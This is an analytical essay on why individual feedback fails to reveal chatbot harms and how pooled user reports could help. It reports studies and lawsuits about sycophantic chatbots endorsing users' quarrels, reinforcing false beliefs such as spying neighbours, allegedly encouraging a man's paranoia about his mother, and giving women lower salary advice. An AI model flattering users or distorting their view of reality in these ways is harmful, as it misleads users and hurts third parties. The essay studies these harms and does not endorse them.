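Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two severe forms were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software. These figures are approximate because a model rated the conversations. In tests, over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, but a one-step error can still turn "moderate" into "severe" or the reverse.

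The ratings in the last column come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That sample did include some signs of distorted value judgements. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were lower where users had already acted against their own values, probably because many of them said so. Some had sent a romantic partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and then told Claude "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted a false belief gave better ratings than average, and in the December sample most such users kept believing it.

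A developer who looked for problems only in thumbs-down conversations would therefore find fewer of these cases than in a random sample of rated conversations. This doesn't prove that users like being misled, because they rated whole conversations. A man may have liked Claude's sympathy while also picking up a false idea about his neighbours, and nobody knows how he would have rated a franker reply.

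### Experiments with flattering chatbots

To find out how sycophantic replies affect users, researchers have to assign replies at random. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people in the United States to discuss a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that disapproved. The endorsed group rated the replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. They also thought themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

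Some of the gap may come from people's dislike of criticism, since the other chatbot disapproved of the participants. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels, and then choose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

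There may be a limit to how much flattery people want. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave 398 people one of four versions of the same model, either to discuss policy questions or to get comments on their emails. On a standard test in which a simulated user keeps pushing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

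In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, some with a chatbot's help and some without. Participants found a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Ordinary chatbots may already flatter people about as much as they like, in which case hardly anyone will complain.

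The same experiment gives a reason not to treat all flattery as harmful. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for what a participant was inclined to do than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together after talking to it than people who decided alone. Even a slanted reply can contain a fact or an objection that the user had missed. Cheng and colleagues found harm and Conlon and Schwardmann did not, but their studies asked different questions. Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots, and their participants described quarrels of which the chatbot heard only one side. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, on standard economics problems.

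People can recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others. But recognising it may not protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but it did not reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to make amends.

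### Differences that only a comparison reveals

The experiment with three chatbots was part of a larger project that included a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants who regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one, though they spent just as much time with other people. No participant could have noticed a loss of 0.19 points in their own life, much less traced it to a chatbot. The researchers found it only by comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups.

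More money is at stake when salary advice differs between men and women. In the main experiment in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, researchers sent four models 80,000 requests in which only the first name and pronouns showed whether the candidate was a man or a woman. The average gap in men's favour ranged from $1,594 with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A matched test changes one feature that ought not to matter and keeps everything else the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces the method to labour economists, who found that employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than applicants with identical CVs and Black-sounding names.

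Complaints would be unlikely to reveal the salary gap. If a woman earns $120,000 and a chatbot tells her to ask for $140,000, she will probably be pleased. Comparing each group's share of reports with its share of users can't help either, because it only works if people file reports.

She might learn very little even by comparing notes with a man. The gaps between the recommendations for men and women ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a man with the same record would get a higher figure than hers in only about 54% to 65% of comparisons. In practice he would also have a different job history, so they could easily attribute the difference to that. The researchers removed those other differences and collected about 10,000 answers for each sex from each model, enough that chance would rarely shift the gap by more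 than about 0.03 standard deviations.

A women-only group might have noticed that chatbots kept suggesting flexible hours, but without seeing the figures men got, it too would have missed that its members' salary figures were low. Members of a group can learn what they share by comparing experiences, but they may need outsiders' experiences to learn that it is unusual.

Advice about what else to negotiate is even harder to check, because a user can look up typical salaries but has no list of the subjects the chatbot didn't raise with her. In an earlier experiment with open-ended questions, 80% of the models' mentions of childcare support came in advice to women, and 89% of their mentions of client engagement came in advice to men.

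Matched tests find only differences that somebody thought to look for, and their results can depend on how the researchers signal the group. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, varied signs of identity in the user's writing and found that models recommended higher salaries for women than for men. The study of pain management describes another project, with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. One audit therefore can't establish a general bias for or against women, and a developer would have to test its own models with the cues its users actually give.

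A matched test also doesn't show which advice was better. A higher target may bring a higher salary, or it may lose the candidate the offer. But if the candidates are identical and employers would treat them alike, one of them is probably getting worse advice. If employers would punish a woman for asking for as much as a man, the lower figure might serve her better, but then the employers are part of the problem as well as the model.

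### People who never use the chatbot

In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants told chatbots about quarrels with other people, who took no part in the conversations. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Someone who doesn't get an apology has no way of knowing that a chatbot advised against it. Sharma and colleagues found similar cases in real use, in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the users' accounts.

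Suzanne Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In December 2025 her estate sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Sam Altman. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) calls the lawsuit the first against an AI company to allege harm to a third party. According to the complaint, which Fortune (2025) quotes, Adams "never used ChatGPT" and did not know that the chatbot was telling her son she was a threat.

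Adams's estate has yet to prove that ChatGPT contributed to her death. Fox News' *Parents sue OpenAI, Sam Altman over teen's suicide* reports that the public chats include no specific discussion of her son killing her or himself, and that the estate says OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history. But if the lawyers' account is right, no complaint channel could have helped Adams, because she could not see the conversations and her son presumably believed what ChatGPT told him. Any figure for harm per user would also leave her out, because she was not a user.

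Some non-users find out that they have been harmed and can complain. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* describes a Californian woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to people she knew. She alleges that OpenAI received at least three warnings about him, and that an employee restored his account after the company's safety system had blocked it. She knew what he had done to her, but the related ChatGPT conversations were in his account.

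### How discussion could change a judgement

Many women came to consciousness-raising groups without thinking of their troubles as wrongs. Many would have seen Anne Forer's examples, such as going without glasses, as an ordinary part of being attractive. If New York Radical Women had put up a box for complaints about men, few people would have mentioned glasses. In Hanisch's group, a woman with no grievance heard the others' answers and could reconsider her own answer.

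A report button can't reveal harms that users don't notice or don't object to. Users who don't press it leave no record of why, and nobody asks them follow-up questions or shows them what the chatbot told other people.

A developer could imitate part of the process by asking a random sample of users, a month after they followed a chatbot's advice, whether they were still glad they had. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots could check in with users periodically. These follow-ups would detect regrets that come too late for a thumbs-down, but they would miss users who still believe what the chatbot told them. Those users may need to meet someone who was told the same thing, as several members of the Human Line Project did.

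A person who changes her mind in a group isn't always right to, since a group can also talk its members into a grievance. She has better reason to change it if she learned something new, such as what the chatbot recommended to a man with her qualifications, than if she only found that everyone else in the room was angry.

### The charge of paternalism

If a woman enjoys a chatbot's encouragement and says so, researchers may seem arrogant for classifying her conversation as harmful, since she knows her own life and they have read at most a transcript. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering in August 2025, partly to protect vulnerable people, some users complained that the change went too far, and Altman promised to bring back some of the chatbot's personality.

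Outsiders can also be wrong about what harms people. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result of their experiment, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people with opposite leanings further apart. A policy based on that prediction would have overruled users to prevent an effect that did not occur. Sharma and colleagues accept that users' high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, and do not consider deference harmful in itself.

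The best reply is that outsiders can judge a conversation by the user's own standards. Sharma and colleagues ask whether a user's actions fit her values, whatever those are. They warn that a chatbot that substitutes its own values for hers risks disempowering her, even if the aim is to help her. The users who regretted sending messages Claude wrote recognized on their own that the words weren't theirs.

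People can approve only of what they know about. A participant who praised a sycophantic chatbot for its objectivity approved of impartial advice, which he wasn't getting. The woman who was pleased with $140,000 had not agreed to a lower figure than a man would get. Suzanne Adams had not approved of anything. Telling the two users this would not overrule them, because they could still follow the advice.

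This reply is convincing when the user lacks a fact that he would consider important. It is weaker when he knows that the chatbot flatters him and likes it anyway. The evidence from warning banners suggests that he will still be influenced, but an adult may accept that, just as he may keep seeking advice from a friend who always takes his side. A developer has to choose some default level of flattery, and it could make the default fairly frank and let users ask for more warmth. That would respect a considered preference without assuming that every thumbs-up expresses one.

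The reply is hardest to apply to a user who believes, with Claude's encouragement, that his neighbours are spying on him. He may never regret the conversation, so a developer can't rely on him to object. But the developer can intervene without questioning the user's values, because the user presumably wants to know whether his neighbours are spying on him, and Claude has told him without good evidence that they are.

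## Why users are not a group with common interests

Users disagree about how warm a chatbot should be, how cautious it should be, and whether its developer may withdraw a model they like, though almost anyone would want to know that a chatbot had misled them about their neighbours. These disagreements are the main objection to comparing users with the women's groups. The women who met in New York in 1968 assumed that they were on the same side, and that a change which helped one of them would probably help the rest. Two ChatGPT users may have nothing else in common, and a change that protects one of them may take away what the other values most.

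### People at a bus stop

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young dealt with a similar problem within feminism. Feminists wanted to speak of women as a collective, but every trait they used to define that collective excluded some women. In *Gender as Seriality* (1994), Young borrowed Jean-Paul Sartre's distinction between a series and a group.

People waiting for a bus are a series. The bus and its timetable put them all in the same position, but each has a separate destination, and a stranger could take anyone's place without changing the queue. In a group, people recognise one another as taking part in something together. A series can become a group. Young wrote that if the bus doesn't come, the passengers may start complaining to one another, swap stories about earlier delays and perhaps agree to share a taxi.

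Young thought of women as a series. Customs, objects and the division of labour put them in similar positions, whether or not they think being women is an important fact about them. Some of them form groups, but no group includes or speaks for all women. Young therefore thought feminism could start from efforts to change particular aspects of women's condition, and coalitions could form around those efforts. She did not want it to start from "women" as a whole.

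ChatGPT's users are also a series, and a more scattered one than a bus queue. They are closer to Sartre's other example, people listening to the same radio programme in separate homes, except that each ChatGPT user has a different conversation. ChatGPT may therefore fail one user while working for everyone else. An exception came in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT‑4o from most users at once, and within hours some of them had begun to act as a group.

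### Why most users stay unorganised

Even people who share an interest often fail to act on it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Suppose a fault in a chatbot wastes $20 worth of each user's time every year, and there are a million users. One of them could spend an evening she values at $40 campaigning for a fix. If her effort raises the chance of success by one in 100,000, it is worth $200 to all the users together, five times the value of her evening. But it is worth only a fiftieth of a cent to her, and if other people campaign and win, she gets the fix anyway. It makes sense for her to stay at home, and the other 999,999 users can reason the same way.

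A company that loses $500,000 a year to the same fault might pay for the whole campaign. Everyone else who wanted the same fix would then benefit for free. Olson argued that large organisations usually survive by making people join or by giving members something that outsiders can't have, such as a professional association's insurance. The Human Line Project's meetings are a benefit of this kind, because people have to join to attend.

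Olson's argument is incomplete. People also campaign because they are angry, feel they ought to or like the company, and the women in Hanisch's group gave up their evenings for a cause none of them could expect to win. Posting a hashtag also takes much less time and effort than attending a meeting. But the argument predicts fairly well which users will organise. Someone whose social life has become slightly less satisfying won't join a campaign about it, while someone who believes OpenAI has taken away her closest friend may campaign for a year. A campaign is good evidence that a change matters a great deal to some people, but poor evidence of what most users want.

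### The model that some blamed and others wanted back

GPT‑4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring and summer of 2025, when some of the worst known cases of harm occurred. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a Californian teenager. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but had also discouraged him from telling his family about his suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and by late November the company faced five lawsuits over deaths.

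Raine's parents sued in the same month that other users demanded GPT‑4o back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes how thousands of people posted petitions, testimonials and protests within hours of GPT‑4o's removal on 7 August. One student told Altman that GPT‑5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT‑4o to paying customers within days. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT‑4o's conversational style and warmth.

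A second dispute began in late September, when users who had chosen GPT‑4o noticed that another model was sometimes answering them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. OpenAI meant this as a safety measure, and a more cautious model might protect a person in a crisis. But the switch also interrupted the conversations that campaigners most wanted to have with GPT‑4o, and a new petition asked OpenAI to stop it.

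In October, OpenAI gave the campaigners some of what they wanted. Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that customers could soon choose a friendlier personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month Turley told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year. The change the campaigners wanted therefore also suited OpenAI's commercial interests, so it is hard to tell how much their complaints achieved by themselves.

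On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had the improvements people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep it in their customised chatbots until 3 April.

The campaign to save GPT‑4o continued after the model's retirement, and *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位), follows it to October. In one petition, campaigners objected to the 0.1% figure because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT‑5 automatically, and free users couldn't choose GPT‑4o at all. The objection is fair, since the share of people who choose a model depends on how many are able to choose it. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside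 OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards and hundreds of paper cranes. By 11 October, the main petition had 23,930 signatures.

The campaigners' requests became smaller over time. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that other people could run it. Failing that, the coalition wanted OpenAI to promise not to delete the weights. OpenAI had not replied by October.

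### What the campaigners asked for

Lai studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT‑4o as a companion, about 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks, and about 6% did both. Many of the attached users felt their companion existed only in this model. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai suggests this is why few people talked about moving to another company's chatbot.

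Lai also found that 27.7% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The two groups expressed grief or betrayal at similar rates. Lai concludes that forcing the change on users helped turn individual grievances into a collective protest. This is plausible, because people who had never met Rui could still agree that customers should be able to choose a model. But people who describe a change as "forced" may already be more inclined to talk about rights, and all the posts came from only 381 accounts.

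A larger study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), followed the hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts, 27,560 contained at least one clear demand.

| What the posts demanded | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain its changes, answer users and take responsibility | 46% |
| That it restore or keep GPT‑4o | 42% |
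| That it stop switching models or altering how they behave | 21% |
| That users control which model they use | 20% |
| That people stop calling GPT‑4o's users addicted or deluded | 13% |
| That others respect the rights or welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
| That OpenAI give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| That it preserve old models or let people run them independently | 4% |
| That it compensate users | 1% |

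The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could contain up to three kinds of demand. They are approximate, since a language model sorted the posts and Wu has not yet tested how reliably it recognised demands. The sample also leaves out people who were glad to see GPT‑4o go, because they had little reason to use the hashtag.

Some observers doubt that the campaigners were judging GPT‑4o on its merits. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment itself a safety problem. That may be true of some campaigners, but a person who had spent months fitting GPT‑4o into a creative business had an ordinary reason to object to losing it overnight.

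### Complaints that point both ways

Users complained in April 2025 that ChatGPT was too flattering, and in August that it was too cold. The two sets of complaints may have come from different people, since users complain mostly about the version they have, and those who like it have no reason to write until it is taken away. A developer that simply acted on complaints could alternate between the two tones for years.

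Counting the people on each side wouldn't settle the matter either, because somebody has to decide how much weight to give each kind of harm. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A few months later, 0.1% chose GPT‑4o on a given day. These are all small minorities of roughly similar size, and some people may belong to all three. Even if those who loved the model outnumbered those it harmed by ten to one, it wouldn't follow that their loss was worse than a death.

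OpenAI lets users choose their chatbot's personality, which resolves part of the conflict because one adult can have a warm chatbot and another a blunt one. This helps less with a man who is becoming delusional, since he may well choose the model that agrees with him. It also would not have helped Suzanne Adams, who had no say in which chatbot her son used.

The two sides shared some interests. The most frequent demand in Wu's data was that OpenAI explain itself and answer people, which Allan Brooks had also wanted when he wrote to the support team. Someone who loved GPT‑4o and someone it had harmed could both sign a petition for clear explanations and replies from humans, and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

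### Women did not agree either

Women had conflicting interests too, which some of the early groups overlooked. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists in Boston, held its own consciousness-raising sessions. In its 1977 statement, the members recalled discovering that other people had considered them all "smart-ugly" because they were clever. Sarachild's group had found that its members played dumb to please men. The Combahee members had developed their minds, and their social lives had suffered greatly for it. They thought that Black women suffered more for this than white women did. They also refused to treat Black men simply as opponents, because Black women and men were fighting racism together.

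The writer bell hooks made a related criticism in *Feminist Theory: From Margin to Center* (1984). Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique* (1963) had described the unhappiness of educated, middle-class, married white housewives as if it were the condition of women in general. Friedan wanted these women to have careers, and hooks asked who would then look after their children and homes. Often it was a poorer woman on low pay. A wife who hires a cleaner has an interest in keeping the cleaner's wages down, even though both are women and neither has a husband who does housework.

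A report channel can repeat Friedan's mistake if the people who write most are taken to represent all users. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study posted about ten times each on average, while hundreds of millions of other users posted nothing under the hashtag.

One conflict among feminists closely resembled the dispute over switching models. In the 1970s, doctors in New York and elsewhere pressured poor women, many of them Black or Puerto Rican, into sterilisation. To protect such women, the Committee to End Sterilization Abuse, which the paediatrician Helen Rodríguez-Trías helped to found, campaigned for a 30-day wait between a woman's consent and the operation. Some supporters of abortion rights opposed the wait. Middle-class white women had often struggled to find a doctor who would sterilise them at all, and they saw a compulsory delay as another obstacle.

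Activists later found a position that could include both women who wanted abortions and women who had been pushed into sterilization. In 1977 some of them founded the Committee for Abortion Rights and Against Sterilization Abuse on the principle that every woman should be free to decide whether to have children. By that principle, a doctor wronged a woman by pushing her into sterilization or by refusing her an abortion. Adding up complaints could not have produced this position, since some women were asking for more restrictions on doctors and others for fewer.

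So a common interest need not exist before people start talking. Olson's calculation takes each person's interests as given, which leaves no room for people to change their view of what they want. According to hooks, women had to build solidarity, and could do so without suffering the same oppression. This seems right, but discussion can't resolve every conflict. The cleaner will still want higher wages and her employer will still want to pay less, and GPT‑4o can't be both kept available and withdrawn. Discussion also requires people who disagree to keep meeting, which is less likely when the model's admirers gather around a hashtag and those it harmed meet in a private support group.

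### Shoppers and drivers who pooled their pay

People who work for the same company under the same pay system can pool their reports more easily. In 2020, workers who delivered groceries for the American company Shipt suspected that a new pay system had cut their earnings. Calacci's *Bargaining with the algorithm* describes a service that let them pool their pay details by text message. Shipt's old system had paid $5 an order plus 7.5% of the bill, so a $100 order earned $12.50. The new formula was secret, but the old one was public, so anyone who knew the size of an order could compare its pay with what it would have earned before.

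In Calacci and Pentland (2022), *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, the results from 140 workers show why they had found the change so confusing. Average pay per order rose, yet almost half of them took an unannounced pay cut. For example, if six workers gain $2 an order and four lose $2, the average rises by 40 cents. An early account of the findings, *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, adds that by October the new system was paying 60% of shoppers less in the latest week. So even these workers did not all share an interest in going back to the old formula. But those who lost pay could now prove it, and the company could no longer answer them by citing only the average.

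FairFare, a more recent project, began in Colorado in 2023. A union of rideshare drivers had failed to get a pay transparency law passed, and some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could quote internal data. Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) recount in *FairFare* how researchers and the union looked for a measure of fair pay and settled on the take rate, the share of the passenger's fare, excluding tips, that Uber keeps.

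The researchers first proposed a code that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. Drivers rejected the idea because a passenger might complain and Uber might then shut the driver out of the app. The researchers had not thought of this risk. They turned instead to an outside service that could copy a driver's whole ride history, including fares, with the driver's permission.

Forty-five drivers contributed 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. Uber kept 30% on average, peaking at about 44% around 2021–2022 and falling to about 24% in 2024. In a survey, the drivers guessed that Uber was taking 55% of their fares, when the true figure for those drivers was 33%. They thought 21% would be fair. Pooling therefore corrected the drivers as well as the company, which a collection of their worst fares would not have done. The 45 were volunteers and may have been unusual, but they contributed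 their good rides along with the bad ones.

Colorado's governor signed a bill in June 2024 on what ride companies must disclose. Since February 2025, they have had to show drivers and passengers, on one screen after each ride, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The law does not limit the take rate or set minimum pay. Organisers told Calacci and colleagues that FairFare had influenced the bill's wording, but the researchers could not trace any phrase to their data. They interviewed only two organisers, who wanted to keep working with them, and one of the researchers worked part-time for the union. In its abstract, the journal version, *FairFare* (2026), makes only the safer claim that the tool helped influence "state-level advocacy".

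The averages were also less useful in the campaign than the organisers had hoped. Rides on which Uber kept 80% or more were more persuasive, and when the data did not support what drivers had been saying, organisers looked for other data that would. A union is entitled to argue for its members, but anyone who wants to know the typical take rate needs data on all the rides.

The method has since spread. Princeton CITP's *Revolutionizing Rideshare* reports that more than 800 drivers have joined FairFare, and the University of Oxford describes a similar study of 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, their inflation-adjusted hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19. *FareShare* (2025) presents a related tool that helps organisers estimate the wages drivers lose when a company deactivates their accounts.

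### Which AI users could do the same

The drivers had several advantages over most chatbot users. They depended on Uber for part or all of their living, so each had a lot to gain. They could measure the problem in dollars and agree on what would count as an improvement. The evidence was in Uber's records, so drivers could share it without having to remember or describe anything. They already had a union they trusted, which could reach them by email, in WhatsApp groups and in person at the local airport. Calacci and colleagues think this trust was essential, because many drivers were wary of researchers.

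Few AI users have all of these advantages, but some groups come close.

| AI users | What is at stake for them | What they could compare | How they could find one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in one hospital who use the same scribe | Patients' safety and their own time | The scribe's drafts and their corrections | Through their employer |
| Programmers whose companies pay for the same tool | Working hours and money | Logs, test results and usage limits | At work and on public forums |
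| People attached to one model | A relationship | Private chats that many would not share | Through hashtags and forums |
| People who ask for advice about salaries | Thousands of dollars, usually without knowing it | The figures the chatbot gave them | No obvious way |
| People who ask an occasional question | Very little | A few short chats | No obvious way |

The doctors are probably in the best position. They share an employer, which is also the scribe company's customer and can threaten to buy from someone else. Yet most of the doctors in the hospital study left no comment, so being in a good position doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Doctors' interests may also differ from their patients'. A doctor may accept a few errors from a scribe that saves her an hour a day, but a patient whose record lists the wrong dose may not.

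Programmers can compare results almost as easily as drivers can compare fares. A large company that pays for thousands of accounts also has the kind of stake that Olson thought would lead someone to act alone. But these users may still want different things. When Anthropic reduced the reasoning that Claude Code did by default, programmers with simple tasks got quicker answers, while those with difficult tasks got worse ones.

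People who ask a chatbot for salary advice have more money at stake than many drivers, but they are in the worst position to organise, because a woman who gets a low figure doesn't know that she belongs to a group with a grievance. An existing organisation, such as a union or professional association, could help by asking its members to send the same question to a chatbot and compare the answers, including those given to members who were satisfied.

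Disabled users may also be able to rely on existing organisations. OpenAI plans to retire ChatGPT's older voice modes on 11 December 2026, and a petition titled *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks the company to keep one of them, partly because some customers depend on it for accessibility. A petition can gather those customers' names, but an association of blind people could find out how many of its members use the old mode, what they can't do with the new one, and whether they all want the same thing.

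## Who receives pooled reports and who can act on them

The people best placed to pool reports about an AI system often have no control over it, and the company that controls it may prefer not to know what they find. For example, an association of blind people could survey its members about ChatGPT's older voice mode, but only OpenAI can decide to keep it. Dai and colleagues designed aggregated individual reporting so that somebody will act on what people report.

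### What the proposal adds

Each reporting mechanism covers one system, such as ChatGPT or the AI scribe in a particular hospital. Anyone the system affects can send a report, including a user's relatives or a doctor's patients. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive to work out how the system behaves, and some findings lead to specific actions. If reports show that a scribe makes mistakes with drugs that patients take on a schedule, the hospital tells the scribe's maker and warns its doctors. If reports show that a new version of ChatGPT is dangerously sycophantic, OpenAI restores the old version and investigates why its tests missed the problem.

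Most existing schemes lack this link to action. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's tone team had doubts about the model, but OpenAI had no rule for how much doubt was enough to stop a launch. Dai and colleagues suspect that OpenAI acted quickly afterwards partly because likes and reposts on X gave a rough count of how many people agreed with the complaints, while Reddit posts about chatbots and spiritual delusions came across as separate personal stories. Dai and colleagues also write that OpenAI has published nothing that explicitly addresses those delusions, which overlooks its October 2025 estimate of psychosis and mania among users. OpenAI did respond far more slowly to the delusions, but publicity may explain only part of the difference, because OpenAI could undo the update by restoring an older model.

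Dai and colleagues know of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for an AI system, so the case for one rests on experiments with existing data and on reporting systems in other fields.

### Developer, client or outsider

The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider.

| Administrator | What it knows | What it can change | What it may conceal |
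|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as OpenAI | Usage figures, model versions, chats | The system itself | How many people complained, and what it found |
| Client, such as a hospital with an AI scribe | Its own staff's use, and often what happened afterwards | Whether and how its staff use the system | Mistakes that could embarrass it or bring lawsuits |
| Outsider, such as a charity or union | What reporters tell it | Nothing directly, though it can publicise, campaign or sue | Results that weaken its case |

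If OpenAI collected the reports, it could quickly sort them by model version, which no outsider can do. But it would also choose the questions on the reporting form, and it could keep the results private.

A hospital has fewer reasons to protect the scribe's reputation, and its doctors know what the patient said, but it sees only its own appointments. A fault that affects one appointment in 10,000 would have occurred about five times in the 50,123 appointments of the hospital study, and might well have drawn no comment. Ten hospitals of that size would have about fifty cases between them, but they would see them together only if they shared their records.

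Outsiders can publish results that a developer would rather keep private, but they have their own interests. For example, the organisers looked for more persuasive data on drivers' pay. A regulator is an outsider that may also be able to order the developer to hand over what it knows.

An outsider and the developer could also split the work, with the outsider holding the reports and publishing the results, and the developer supplying the usage figures. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful events with independent researchers and public health authorities. They also want the records to include borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, which would provide some of the comparison missing from the 19 chat logs they studied.

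### Answering complaints and looking for patterns

The effect of a report depends on what the administrator does with it, as two American public systems show. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates many lenders and other financial companies, passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. The vaccine reporting scheme looks for patterns rather than trying to settle individual cases.

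A company can answer every complaint without fixing the problem. Suppose a bank wrongly charges 50,000 customers a $12 fee, and 300 of them complain. If the bank refunds only those 300, it pays out $3,600 and keeps the $596,400 it took from the other 49,700.

Dai and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, insights from the finance complaints have led to no further enforcement or legislation. That probably understates how the Bureau uses the complaints. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows it to place some companies under supervision on the basis of complaints. In December 2024 it placed Google's payments company under supervision, citing consumers' complaints about errors and fraud. Google sued, and the Bureau withdrew the order in 2025. Supervision is not a penalty, so this doesn't refute the claim about enforcement, but the Bureau had plainly looked beyond the individual complaints.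 It has also long said that complaints inform its enforcement, though outsiders can seldom tell how much they mattered in a given case.

The broader criticism is more convincing. Dai and colleagues point out that academic researchers have found troubling patterns by analysing the finance complaints together, but the system itself mainly offers each customer a reply. A chatbot developer that copied it might have given Allan Brooks a much better answer without finding out how many other people also needed one.

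### A pattern that Mozilla could not make YouTube fix

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tried to investigate YouTube from outside. In 2020 and 2021 it asked volunteers to install RegretsReporter, a browser extension for reporting videos they wished they hadn't watched. YouTube had recommended about 71% of the videos they reported.

That percentage alone proves little, because people may find most of their videos through recommendations. Mozilla also calculated that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for, which is better evidence against the recommendations. The volunteers were not typical viewers, since they had chosen to install a tool for reporting bad videos. But the same volunteers both searched and followed recommendations, so a general dislike of YouTube can't easily explain the difference. The rate of regret was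 60% higher in countries where English is not a primary language.

YouTube responded to the study publicly but never said whether it had changed its recommendations as a result. Mozilla could not order a change or inspect the algorithm, so nobody outside YouTube can tell whether the volunteers' reports made any difference. Dai and colleagues still regard the project as a success for aggregation, because YouTube could no longer dismiss their complaints as isolated anomalies.

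### Why incident databases and flaw reports are not enough

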